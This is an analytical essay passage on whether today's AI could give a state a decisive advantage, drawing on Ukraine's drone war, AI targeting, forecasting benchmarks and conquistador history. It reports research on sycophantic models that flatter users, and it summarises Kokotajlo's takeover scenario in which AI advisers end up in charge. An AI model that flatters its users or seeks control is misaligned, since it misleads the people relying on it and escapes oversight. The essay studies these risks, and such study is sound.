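
Ukraine has changed remarkably fast under the pressure of war. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's Soviet-inherited arms industry was corrupt and slow to change. Within three years, the country had built an agile drone sector, according to *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A 2023 CSIS paper, *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, notes that Ukrainian volunteers could field useful military AI software in weeks, while many parts of the Pentagon struggled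 to do so with far more time and money.

Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that it now takes as little as two weeks, or 26 to 52 times as fast at best. The gain seems to have come from looser rules, with AI playing little or no part. Ukraine could accept more failures because the drones were cheap and plentiful. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. A ministry could not safely field a missile-defence system on the same terms, dropping it only after it failed.

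The AI on Ukrainian drones is fairly modest, but it makes a large difference. One company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones for each one that arrives, down from 6.7, which has the same effect as producing five times as many drones. Human skill still matters a great deal, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

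Ukraine also pools its drone footage. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews, and that this video could be used to train AI. The US Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce, according to an official Steckler cites. In 2024, a US Army project manager said the Army's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape".

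But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) finds that Russia has also adapted, by taking drone innovations from outside its formal arms industry and scaling them up. Bondar reports a Ukrainian analysis of captured V2U drones, which found no equipment for operator control but enough computing power to run AI on board. The drones appear to choose their own targets. Steckler, writing four months later, says that all uncrewed systems still need at least one human pilot. The V2U may be a rare exception, or one of these accounts may be wrong.

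Steckler also notes that Ukraine's leaders initially resisted small piloted drones and, later, drones guided by fibre-optic cable. Russia gained an early advantage as a result. The war pushed Ukraine to remove many of its institutional barriers, as the argument about existing AI implies it would, but Russia was removing some of its own at the same time. Neither has come close to a decisive strategic advantage over the other, let alone over the world.

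### American strategy and the Iran campaign

In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a strategy ordering the US military to become an "AI-first" force. According to the strategy, this requires reinventing how the military operates as well as adding AI to existing routines. Hegseth therefore seems to accept something close to the second premise. But the strategy is not evidence that the military has made these changes.

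The use of AI for targeting had already spread far enough to matter in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces found and managed targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Steckler's study, said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude to the operators' workflow had raised it to 5,000. If these figures are right, adding an existing model to a process that already used AI let the military process five times as many targets.

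The campaign did not speed up by the same factor. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, but could apparently process nearly 15 times as many. Aircraft, munitions and commanders' decisions presumably limited the number of strikes. Processing targets even faster would have made little difference, just as a perfect model does little for the ministry that still has 70 days of other work.

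The larger number of strikes also didn't bring the results Washington wanted. A military can carry out a plan very efficiently even when the plan doesn't work. Steckler writes that the American and Israeli bombing struggled to produce favourable strategic outcomes, and compares the count of targets to the count of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

Treating every delay as waste is also dangerous. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its weapons-testing office and 80% to its budget. Two former directors of the office warned that soldiers could receive new equipment that fails in combat. Steckler would keep rigorous testing for complex weapons and human authority over the use of force, even if that slowed things somewhat. A state that abolished both would look better coordinated until a weapon failed or hit the wrong people.

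### Whether diffusion is slow everywhere

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly whoever is in charge. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products across society. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. For example, factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took decades to learn to rearrange the whole factory around electric power.

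Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which includes much of what a state does. If they are right, the second premise is largely true, but the third looks much weaker. A well-run government might need fifteen years to adopt AI where a badly run one needs twenty-five. That ten-year lead is long, but other states would have fifteen years to notice it developing.

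Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that people have taken up AI unusually quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. They also expect much more capable systems to speed up research and get around many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of adoption. A customs officer can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but her office may take years to change its forms, its software and the law that requires two human signatures. In McKinsey's survey, most people reported personal gains from AI but few firms reported higher profits, which is consistent with this difference. Easy individual adoption also helps every state, so it gives none of them much of a lead. The prospect of much better AI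 can't help a state that has to work with existing models.

A defender of the third premise could still point to differences in speed between states. Ukraine's testing reforms took far less than a generation, while America's fitness test took twelve years even though it involved no difficult technology. Some institutions are much faster than others, but it is harder to find a great power that is fast across its whole government in peacetime while its main rivals stay slow.

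### Whether AI could do the coordinating

A state might also use AI to solve the coordination problem itself. Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, made a similar argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can.

Companies can spread their fixed costs over more sales as they grow. Dai says they stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Employees have their own aims, hide information from each other and need supervision. If every worker were a copy of an AGI loyal to the chief executive, nearly all the costs that come from conflicting aims would disappear. A country could then put its whole economy under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a single ruler, and outcompete countries that refused.

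Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling if human-level AI could be made loyal to a particular person, but he questioned how much of the difficulty of coordination comes from conflicting aims. At large companies, he had shared the company's aims but couldn't easily understand its plan, which was huge and complicated. Even loyal workers would still have to communicate. Dai replied that a company could let its divisions run almost independently and step in only where coordination helped. Shah came to think that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat doubtful, recalling that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets.

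Existing AI doesn't meet Dai's assumptions. METR's tests suggest that current models are too unreliable on long tasks to replace a whole ministry, so people with their own aims would remain in charge of most of the work. AI might still make coordination somewhat easier by reducing the number of officials needed. Suppose it raised output per official by half, close to the main estimate for the software company described earlier. A ministry of 1,000 could then do the same work with 667 people, and the number of possible pairs of colleagues would fall by more than half, from 499,500 to about 222,000.

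That overstates the reduction, because no ministry makes every official talk to every other official. If each official reports only to a central office, the number of links falls by just a third. Rivals with similar models can also make similar cuts.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to doubt that one mind could run everything. He argued in 1945 that a central planner can't gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. For instance, a shipping agent may know which ship is about to leave half empty, but the ship will have sailed by the time a distant planner finds out. He concluded that the person on the spot should usually decide.

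Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns more local knowledge into data that can travel, and it lets headquarters process much more of that data. In their model, N local managers each have an asset, and headquarters can handle K of them at a time. Coordinating the assets multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working without headquarters gets only a share α of the ordinary return. Once local knowledge can be transferred, central control does better whenever

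λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 similar managers and α = 0.2, this condition requires coordination to multiply the return by about 12 if headquarters can handle only 10 of their assets. If AI lets headquarters handle 50, the required factor falls to 2.4. But if the knowledge can't be transferred at all, under the model, it is better to leave the managers in control.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write about future AI that can do all human cognitive work, but they show that much simpler technology has already centralised some decisions. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Existing AI could probably do something similar for an army's supply depots.

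A well-coordinated state would have more trouble near the front line. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines can fail in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times. An enemy can create such situations on purpose. US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera, Steckler recalls, by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, which a human sentry would probably have noticed.

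The economist Carl Benedikt Frey objects to centralisation because new ideas come from many people trying different things. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that Soviet planners could manage standard operations but floundered when technology became uncertain. He sees a similar danger in China, where licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable firms. Provincial experiments have declined, and officials chase crude targets such as the number of patents. Beijing may get more obedience this way, but that won't help it work out which uses of AI are worthwhile.

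Frey's own history gives some support to the argument about existing AI, though. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and France's planners did well while progress was predictable. These coordinated economies were good at improving existing technologies but struggled to find new ones. A state that wants to get more from today's AI would also be starting with an existing technology.

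Good coordination may be enough for processing benefit claims or routing supplies. War is less predictable because the enemy keeps adapting. Ukraine's leaders doubted fibre-optic drones until demand from the front overrode them. If headquarters alone had been allowed to experiment, soldiers would probably have waited longer for those drones.

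## What strong institutional epistemics would add

Ukraine was slow to act on fibre-optic drones because knowledge from the front took too long to change leaders' minds. A state with strong institutional epistemics would make this kind of mistake less often. The argument that existing AI could give such a state a decisive strategic advantage assumes that today's models could help it avoid these mistakes.

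Institutional epistemics has four parts that an outsider could measure separately. In an army that wants to cross a river, the engineers should make calibrated forecasts, meaning that about 70% of the bridges they give a 70% chance of holding do hold. Officers should report these forecasts honestly to their general, even if she has already promised the president a crossing. The general should let the evidence affect her decision. If a bridge collapses anyway, the army should find the cause and fix it before the next river.

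A state needs all four, because even excellent engineers are of little use to a general who never hears from them. Researchers know far more about forecasting than about the other three, partly because forecasts are easy to score.

### Calibrated forecasts

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored four forecasting tournaments in which five university teams looked for better ways to predict world events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. The project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

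IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score. For a yes-or-no question the score is

(p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. Someone who says 90% gets 0.02 when right and 1.62 when wrong, so false confidence is expensive.

The project recruited people with the right habits of mind, trained them in probability, and put them in teams. It also grouped the top 2% each year, whom it called superforecasters, in teams of their own. To combine the forecasts, it converted each probability to odds, averaged the logarithms, and multiplied the result by a number a:

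log(P / (1 − P)) = a × average of log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

If everyone says 70% and a is 2, the combined forecast P is about 84%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. The method also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%.

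A government can't expect to improve on its own analysts by that much. Journalists have reported that the project's amateurs beat CIA analysts with access to secrets by 30%. The claim seems to come from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which found a gap of about 35% on a somewhat different comparison. The study compared the analysts' prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, with survey forecasts that the project combined using its best formula. When the project ran its own market, the difference from the analysts' market was small. Oliver, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the study covered 139 questions and that few of the volunteers were superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

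*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) distinguishes the claim that good forecasters beat the public, which seems sound, from the claim that they beat experts. Much of the gap between forecasters and experts may have come from how the project combined its forecasts. If so, a reforming state could improve its forecasts without replacing its analysts, by changing how it combines their judgments.

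### The record of AI forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

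Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Like its rivals, it used general-purpose language models. This is a clear example of capability overhang, because existing models could forecast very well once someone gave them the right data and instructions. But it also counts against the third premise, because a rival state can build a leading forecaster if one man can do it in his spare time.

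The cup doesn't attract all the best human forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters (Pros). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores over six seasons. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

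| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

By 2026, the bots nearly matched the Pros. In February of that year, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer season.

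Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the AI about 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it.

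Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often, but they made these predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. To account for this, the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical extrapolation that, it acknowledges, grows less reliable with time.

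Good Judgment also suspects the bots of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters as of August 2026 and found that none had beaten the market price after correcting for the number of tests, and neither had the superforecasters.

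For a state, whether forecasters copy market odds matters more than who is ahead in a forecasting tournament. Anyone can look up the market's odds on an election, so a forecaster who repeats them adds nothing. Intelligence agencies care about questions with no market, such as whether a rival's secret submarine is on schedule. Success in public tournaments is only indirect evidence that a forecaster can answer such questions.

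Governments want to know what will happen if they act, for instance how a rival would respond to a blockade. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement. Nobody has properly tested AI on forecasts decades ahead, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

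There may also be a limit to how predictable the world is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The blogger still sees about a 70% chance that AI will eventually forecast far better than the best humans. A state restricted to existing AI couldn't count on that, although it could build better tools around its current models.

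AI forecasts could make a ministry's judgement worse. A bot that reads the news will also read stories an enemy has planted. Easy access to forecasts may also make officials confident in areas where forecasting has a poor record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

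AI clearly lowers the cost of forecasting. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price a defence ministry could check thousands of routine assumptions that nobody now checks. Its rivals could do the same, since the forecasting companies sell to any paying customer. One of these companies, Mantic, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

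### Honest reporting upward

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had roughly a 30% chance of success but told him it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later explained that they had expected people to take this as "not too good". Mellers and colleagues write that Kennedy allegedly took it more favourably.

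Suppose Kennedy valued success at +1 and failure at −1. With a 30% chance of success, the plan's expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it is not worth trying. If he understood "a fair chance" as 60%, the expected value becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the same plan looks worth trying. The chiefs could have prevented this misunderstanding without AI by writing down a number.

Other distortions build up as a report moves through the ranks. If a warning passes through five offices and each has a 10% chance of softening it, the warning reaches the top intact only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A model that reads all the field reports and summarises them directly for the minister would remove most of those steps. The minister could also ask it which reports contradict the official summary. Existing AI seems well able to do this, provided someone can check the summaries against a sample of the originals.

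Better summaries of intelligence reports may not help much if the reports contain little insight. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market. On average, reading the reports did not make analysts' own forecasts more accurate. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, questioned whether the evidence could show that the market was more accurate.

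AI can also be a new source of dishonesty, because models tend to flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers as higher in quality.

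Those participants were asking about quarrels rather than wars, but the last result is still worrying for any government. A minister who tries several models and keeps the one she finds most helpful might pick the most flattering one. Her office could reduce the risk by hiding her opinion from the model or asking it to argue against her plan. But a leader who punishes frank advisers may not want frank answers from a model either.

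### The autocrat's information problem

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace think AI could make this problem especially bad in autocracies. Their 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Spirals of Delusion*, responds to the common fear that AI will make dictatorships more efficient by letting them process everything centrally.

People under an autocrat hide what they think, and officials hide what has gone wrong. A model trained on the resulting data learns a distorted picture of the country. The ruler may then trust its output more than a courtier's advice, because it looks objective. If he acts on it and punishes anyone who objects, the next round of data will match his view even more closely. Democracies have harmful feedback loops too, but elections, courts and a free press give them other ways to find out that something is wrong.

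AI could let a ruler bypass dishonest subordinates. China's automatic air pollution monitors show how this can work, though they use simple automation rather than AI. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared pollution readings just before and just after Chinese cities switched to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose 35% immediately after the switch because local officials could no longer understate them.

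Each argument seems right about a different kind of information. Sensors can track shells, fuel and trucks, and existing AI can analyze far more of this data than any human staff could. Loyalty and morale are harder to measure because people hide them from machines as well as from each other. Russia's leaders apparently expected weak resistance when they invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a better count of Ukrainian tanks wouldn't have corrected a mistake about whether Ukrainians would fight.

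Existing language models also weaken the argument in *Spirals of Delusion* somewhat, because they learn from text written all over the world, not just from one country's censored data. An autocrat could get a less filtered view from a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the model would still depend on his own officials for much of its information about his country, and they could censor its answers before he saw them. An autocracy that wanted honest information could therefore get more of it from AI than it does now, but its ruler may have built the system to avoid hearing it.

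### Decisions that follow the evidence

Good forecasts often go unused. Between 2010 and 2020 the US intelligence community sponsored two crowd-forecasting platforms, one using a prediction market and the other an algorithm from the IARPA tournaments. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that it struggled to incorporate the platforms' forecasts into its analysis. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses several reasons such efforts struggle, including where the forecasting office sits in the bureaucracy, how easy the platform is to use, and who writes the questions.

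This is some of the best evidence for the second premise. The American government had paid for a method and tested it in large tournaments, but then failed to make it part of ordinary work, a problem that chips or better models would not have solved.

A minister can't decide what to do from a probability alone. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it. A minister who hears that a neighbour has a 20% chance of closing its border will want to ask about grain, refugees and what would happen if she offered a loan. A human team would need weeks to answer. Existing AI can respond at once, but it has a poor record on conditional questions like these, so she has reason to be careful with its answers.

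Officials who do use AI may trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students working without one.

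Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the same problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security scenario, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

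The participants were members of the public, and trained officers might behave differently. If the pattern holds for officials, a state that sent them all on a two-day AI course might turn cautious novices into overconfident ones. It would need to train them long enough to learn where the tools fail, which would give rivals a chance to catch up.

### Correction after error

An organisation can't learn from its forecasts unless it checks how accurate they were. Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence did not systematically assess the accuracy of its estimates. Critics remembered a handful of famous failures, which defenders thought were unrepresentative, but nobody had the data to settle the matter.

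Existing AI could make scoring predictions much less work. A model could read twenty years of reports, pick out every prediction, and match each one with what happened. Analysts would have to check a sample, particularly where the original wording was vague, but an agency could learn fairly quickly which of its desks are overconfident.

Developers can also give an AI forecaster only the information available on some past date, see what it predicts, change its instructions, and try again, which no one can do with a human. But the underlying model may already have learned what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, cites this problem as a reason to distrust claims of parity with superforecasters that depend on such tests. An agency that tuned its system on leaked answers would wrongly believe it had learned from its mistakes.

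A state also needs the power to fix the errors it finds. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews research on how states turn AI resources into usable capabilities. Tran calls one requirement "authoritative corrigibility", meaning that evidence of a problem reaches a body with the power to demand a response and carry out a correction. He also stresses that a workable alternative must still exist. A ministry that has rewritten its software around one supplier's model and retrained all its staff may discover that the model is bad and still be unable to replace it for years.

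*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends that after each operation, armed forces review where AI helped or failed, and that they set up independent boards to investigate every failure. Air accident investigators work similarly. Such boards slow things down a little, but without them a faster army can repeat the same mistake more often.

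It's hard to say which state does this best. Tran compares the United States, China and France, and finds that published indicators provide a good deal of information about their resources but largely don't measure how well they correct errors. Public English-language evidence on China is especially uneven. Supporting a claim that a particular government could get ahead of its rivals through better epistemics would require data that nobody seems to have.

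### Whether tight coordination suppresses dissent

A state that wants everyone to follow one plan may discourage people from saying the plan is wrong. Coordination would then conflict with good judgement, and the argument depends on the state having both.

Statistics gives one reason to value disagreement. Suppose N analysts each estimate something with a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

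σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If 100 analysts make independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that figure is 0.71σ, barely better than the 0.79σ for four such analysts. Analysts who all repeat the party line have highly correlated errors, so adding more of them hardly improves the average.

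AI could produce the same effect without any censorship. If all ministries start their analysis from the same model's draft, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A state can lessen the problem by using different models, and the best forecasting systems already combine models from several firms and have them debate. But adding more forecasters doesn't help if most are bad. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the ten best.

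The IARPA tournaments suggest that cooperation can improve forecasts. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to work in teams or alone, and the teams did better four years in a row. Team members shared information and competed against other teams. But they were volunteers, so they didn't risk their careers by disagreeing with a superior.

One way to get both is to let people argue freely until the leadership decides and then expect everyone to carry out the decision. Communist parties have long professed this principle under the name of democratic centralism, but their leaders have often shut down the argument before the decision too. Many errors also appear only after the decision, when the principle discourages objections. For example, the US Army's programme to pair Apache helicopters with slower Shadow drones needed someone to object in its fifth year, when everyone was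 busy carrying it out.

The state would need to act in unison while protecting people who report that its actions are failing. Nothing makes this impossible, but needing both makes visible obedience a poor guide to which state is likely to succeed. The country that reorganises fastest may not notice if it has done so badly.

### A threshold of epistemics and coordination

Some writers on AI risk hope that better judgement and coordination could eventually reinforce themselves. The online essay *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* proposes that AI could help whole societies reason, coordinate and steer their institutions. It suggests that beyond some possibly high threshold of competence at this, a society could largely eliminate the risk of a man-made catastrophe that ends civilisation. The aim is to keep humanity safe, not to help one country dominate the others.

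In the discussion below the essay, its author says he thinks people could get a lot more from current models. He thinks Claude 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, may be good enough for uses that require everyone to have their own assistant. Harder tasks such as international coordination might need better AI but fewer users. He also suspects that there is a tipping point at which a society becomes sensible enough to put more effort into becoming more sensible.

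Whether such a point exists depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each round of reform produces a gain r times as large as the last. If r is 0.5, the gains shrink quickly and add up to only twice the first one, but if r is 1.1, they keep growing. A state with r above 1 would pull steadily ahead of rivals with r below 1, as the third premise requires. But nobody has measured r for any government, and it would probably fall as the easy reforms ran out.

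One commenter said that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to do more for sensible decision-making than today's language models, but it made some things better and others worse. Another asked why the result wouldn't be a few factions, each peaceful and well coordinated internally, that are wrong about something crucial and hostile to one another. If those factions were states, the result would be an arms race between well-run rivals.

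The most common objection is that institutions change too slowly. In a related discussion, one participant doubted that large institutions could change in less than about three years, even with AI's help, and worried that dangerous AI might arrive sooner. That deadline doesn't apply to a state using only existing AI, but slow reform is still a problem because three years is enough time for a rival to buy the same models and hire away some of the people who made them work.

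*Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, a similar essay, expresses hope that tools such as prediction markets could rapidly improve how people cooperate. A commenter replied that people can also "coordinate on a mistaken goal". Another thought that research, markets and good voting rules had mostly solved the problem of deciding what to do, and that the hard part was doing it.

### From judging well to acting

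In some fields, better judgement is almost enough by itself to succeed. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. A trader who knows that a price is wrong needs only an account and some money, because the market already has other traders to bet against.

A government has no such market for most of what it wants. If its analysts correctly give a neighbour a 90% chance of running out of air-defence missiles by March, that forecast is very useful if the government has aircraft ready to fly, but of little use if they are waiting for engines. Good forecasts don't reform procurement or doctrine, which the government relies on to buy the engines and change how pilots train.

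fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* argues that even small improvements in accuracy could matter because a single national security decision can have enormous consequences. Over many years, a state that avoided foolish wars and cancelled bad weapons early would probably become much stronger than one that didn't. But most of that benefit comes from avoiding losses, and a state could avoid every blunder without finding a way to defeat its rivals. Sometimes accurate analysis will show that no good plan exists, especially when an attacker would need near certainty before striking first. If the chiefs had told Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a 30% chance of success, he might have called it off, but he would still have had no better plan for removing Castro.

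## Historical cases of modest technology used with superior skill

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish forces brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, and the Portuguese seized several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Their weapons were better than those of most of their opponents, but perhaps not by enough to explain such victories. If skill explains the rest, a state that used ordinary AI unusually well might also achieve far more than we would expect from its resources.

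Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that skill made up much of the difference. He was asking whether a future AI could take over the world, so his argument needs some changes before it applies to a state using today's models.

### The conquistador argument

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage, then beat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him for invading without permission. An uprising drove him out of the capital in 1520, but he returned the next year with a huge army of local allies and captured it.

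Francisco Pizarro entered the vast Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed and captured him and gave orders to the empire through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut other traders out. His enemies also had guns, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

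Kokotajlo gives technology part of the credit for the Spanish conquests, but he doubts that it was enough to explain them. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, Kokotajlo doesn't think they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy. They could tell which promises they could safely break and which outrages people would tolerate, and they were good at winning allies. Their opponents often misjudged them. The Incas apparently didn't expect a man with 168 soldiers to kidnap an emperor in front of his own army.

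Kokotajlo attributes the skill of the Spanish and Portuguese commanders to experience, since it would be odd if one corner of Europe had happened to produce so many brilliant ones at once. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro could also learn from Cortés, while the Incas seem to have known nothing about the fall of the Aztecs.

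Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need an overwhelming technological lead to take over. It might succeed "without any new physical technologies at all", using better software to fly drones, aim missile defences, break into networks, analyse intelligence and spread propaganda. He also imagines a war between groups of humans in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

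A state would need only the first half of that story, and its leaders would still be in charge at the end. That makes success easier, because nobody has to build an AI capable of ruling. But the state's rivals can use the same AI advisers. Cortés's experience was valuable partly because the Aztecs had no way to get it, whereas a government under threat today could ask a widely available model what its attacker was likely to try next.

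The conquistadors are also poor evidence for the value of coordination, because they were badly divided. Pizarro fought other Spaniards in the middle of his conquest. Afonso took the port of Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival and later lost his post through intrigue at home. Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that they succeeded anyway. They learned quickly and exploited their enemies' divisions, so their success is better evidence for the value of good judgement.

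### Epidemics and civil war

Matthew Barnett, whose criticism Kokotajlo acknowledges, argued that disease mattered much more than skill. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity to them. Barnett pointed out that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had immunity to those diseases, and malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine.

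Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and argued that it couldn't have changed the odds enough to matter. If a small force conquered an empire that had been 10,000 times its size before disease killed 90% of the people, the force still beat an opponent 1,000 times its size.

Barnett thought this badly underestimated the damage. When nine people in ten die, the survivors also lose their officials, their harvests and their chain of command. If a state's power were proportional to the cube of its population, the survivors would have 0.1³, or 0.1%, of its original power. The empire's effective advantage would then shrink from 10,000:1 to 10:1, which a small force with steel and horses might overcome without any special cunning.

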